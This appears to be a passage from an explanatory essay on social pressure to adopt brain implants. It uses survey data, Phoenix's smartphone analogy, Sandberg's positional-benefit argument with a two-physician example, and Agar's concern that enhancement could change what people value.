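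The most recent figures come from a survey of 500 US consumers by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported in EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* in November 2026. Thirty-nine percent were interested in brain sensing without surgery for sleep, focus or mood, and 29 percent would use devices controlled by thought. This suggests a market for headbands but provides little evidence about demand for implants.

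### Whether the holdouts would give in

The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix expects the reluctance to pass. In his 2026 TED talk, which Center for Genetics and Society (2026) quotes, he predicted that a colleague would get a chip first and that his listeners would hold out for a while, as they had with smartphones. "But eventually, you won't," he said, because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with".

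The surveys can't refute him, since people often change their minds about a product once they can buy it. Americans also expect the pressure he describes. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* found that 60 percent thought most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if chips became widespread. People already use AI despite worrying about it. Rainie and Anderson found that 65 percent of US adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025, and that 39 percent of users felt they were becoming too dependent on these models for answers.

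But a smartphone is a poor comparison, because getting one doesn't require surgery and its owner can leave it at home. Sandberg notes that upgrading a phone takes a trip to a store, whereas upgrading an implant would mean going to a hospital to have something removed from the brain. Familiarity with the technology may not make people much more willing to accept it. Among Americans who had heard at least a little about brain chips, 19 percent thought they were a good idea for society, compared with 13 percent of all respondents, but 55 percent thought they were a bad idea, about the same share as among all respondents. *Factors influencing the social acceptance of brain-computer interface technology*, a study of the Chinese public, notes that people in long interviews sometimes move from accepting the technology to rejecting it.

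Phoenix's prediction also assumes that merged workers would outperform both colleagues who use the same AI through a screen and the AI working alone. Where the AI does better alone, as it did in many of the experiments on human-AI teams, an employer would have no reason to reward anyone for having surgery. The pressure to merge might therefore last only as long as people can still improve the AI's results.

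### Whether giving in would be a choice

If implants did bring an advantage, everyone might accept them and be no better off. Sandberg distinguishes absolute benefits from positional ones, which come only from having more of something than others do. Tall men tend to be more successful, for example, but if everyone grew taller, nobody would gain.

Suppose two equally good physicians apply for one research post. If neither has an implant, each has a 50 percent chance. If only one has it, she gets the post. If both have it, each is back to 50 percent, and both have had brain surgery. Each does better by getting the implant whatever the other does, so both freely choose it, although both would have preferred that neither did.

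Implants with absolute benefits would be different. If the physicians' implants helped them find more cures, patients would gain even if neither physician got ahead of the other. Sandberg thinks a society of somewhat smarter people would be better for everyone in it, including those who weren't enhanced. He jokes that it may therefore be rational for each person to want everyone else enhanced.

Pressure doesn't by itself prevent a choice. People learn to use computers because their jobs require it, and few would say they were forced. Whether a choice is real depends largely on what a person would lose by refusing. Someone who can turn down an implant and still have an income, medical care and a say in how her society uses AI has a real choice. If she would lose all of these by refusing, her signature on a consent form is weak evidence of what she wants.

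Some US states have banned employers from requiring implants, according to Pew. Such a law would protect a physician from pressure from her employer, but not from competition from a rival who volunteers for the surgery. A guaranteed income would protect her more, because she could afford to lose her job.

Children can't make this choice. The columnist Parmy Olson writes that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until implants like Neuralink's are ready. Parents who don't want an implant for their child may still fear that the child will fall behind without one. In Pew's survey, 73 percent expected that if gene editing to lower a baby's risk of serious disease became widespread, most parents would feel pressure to use it.

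Agar's argument gives a reason not to rely on any satisfaction holdouts might report after giving in. He calls radical enhancement a transformative change because it alters how people value their own lives, and he compares it to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which those who have changed see nothing to regret. If the physician's implant made her care less about doing her own thinking, she would be satisfied with an arrangement she now has good reason to refuse.
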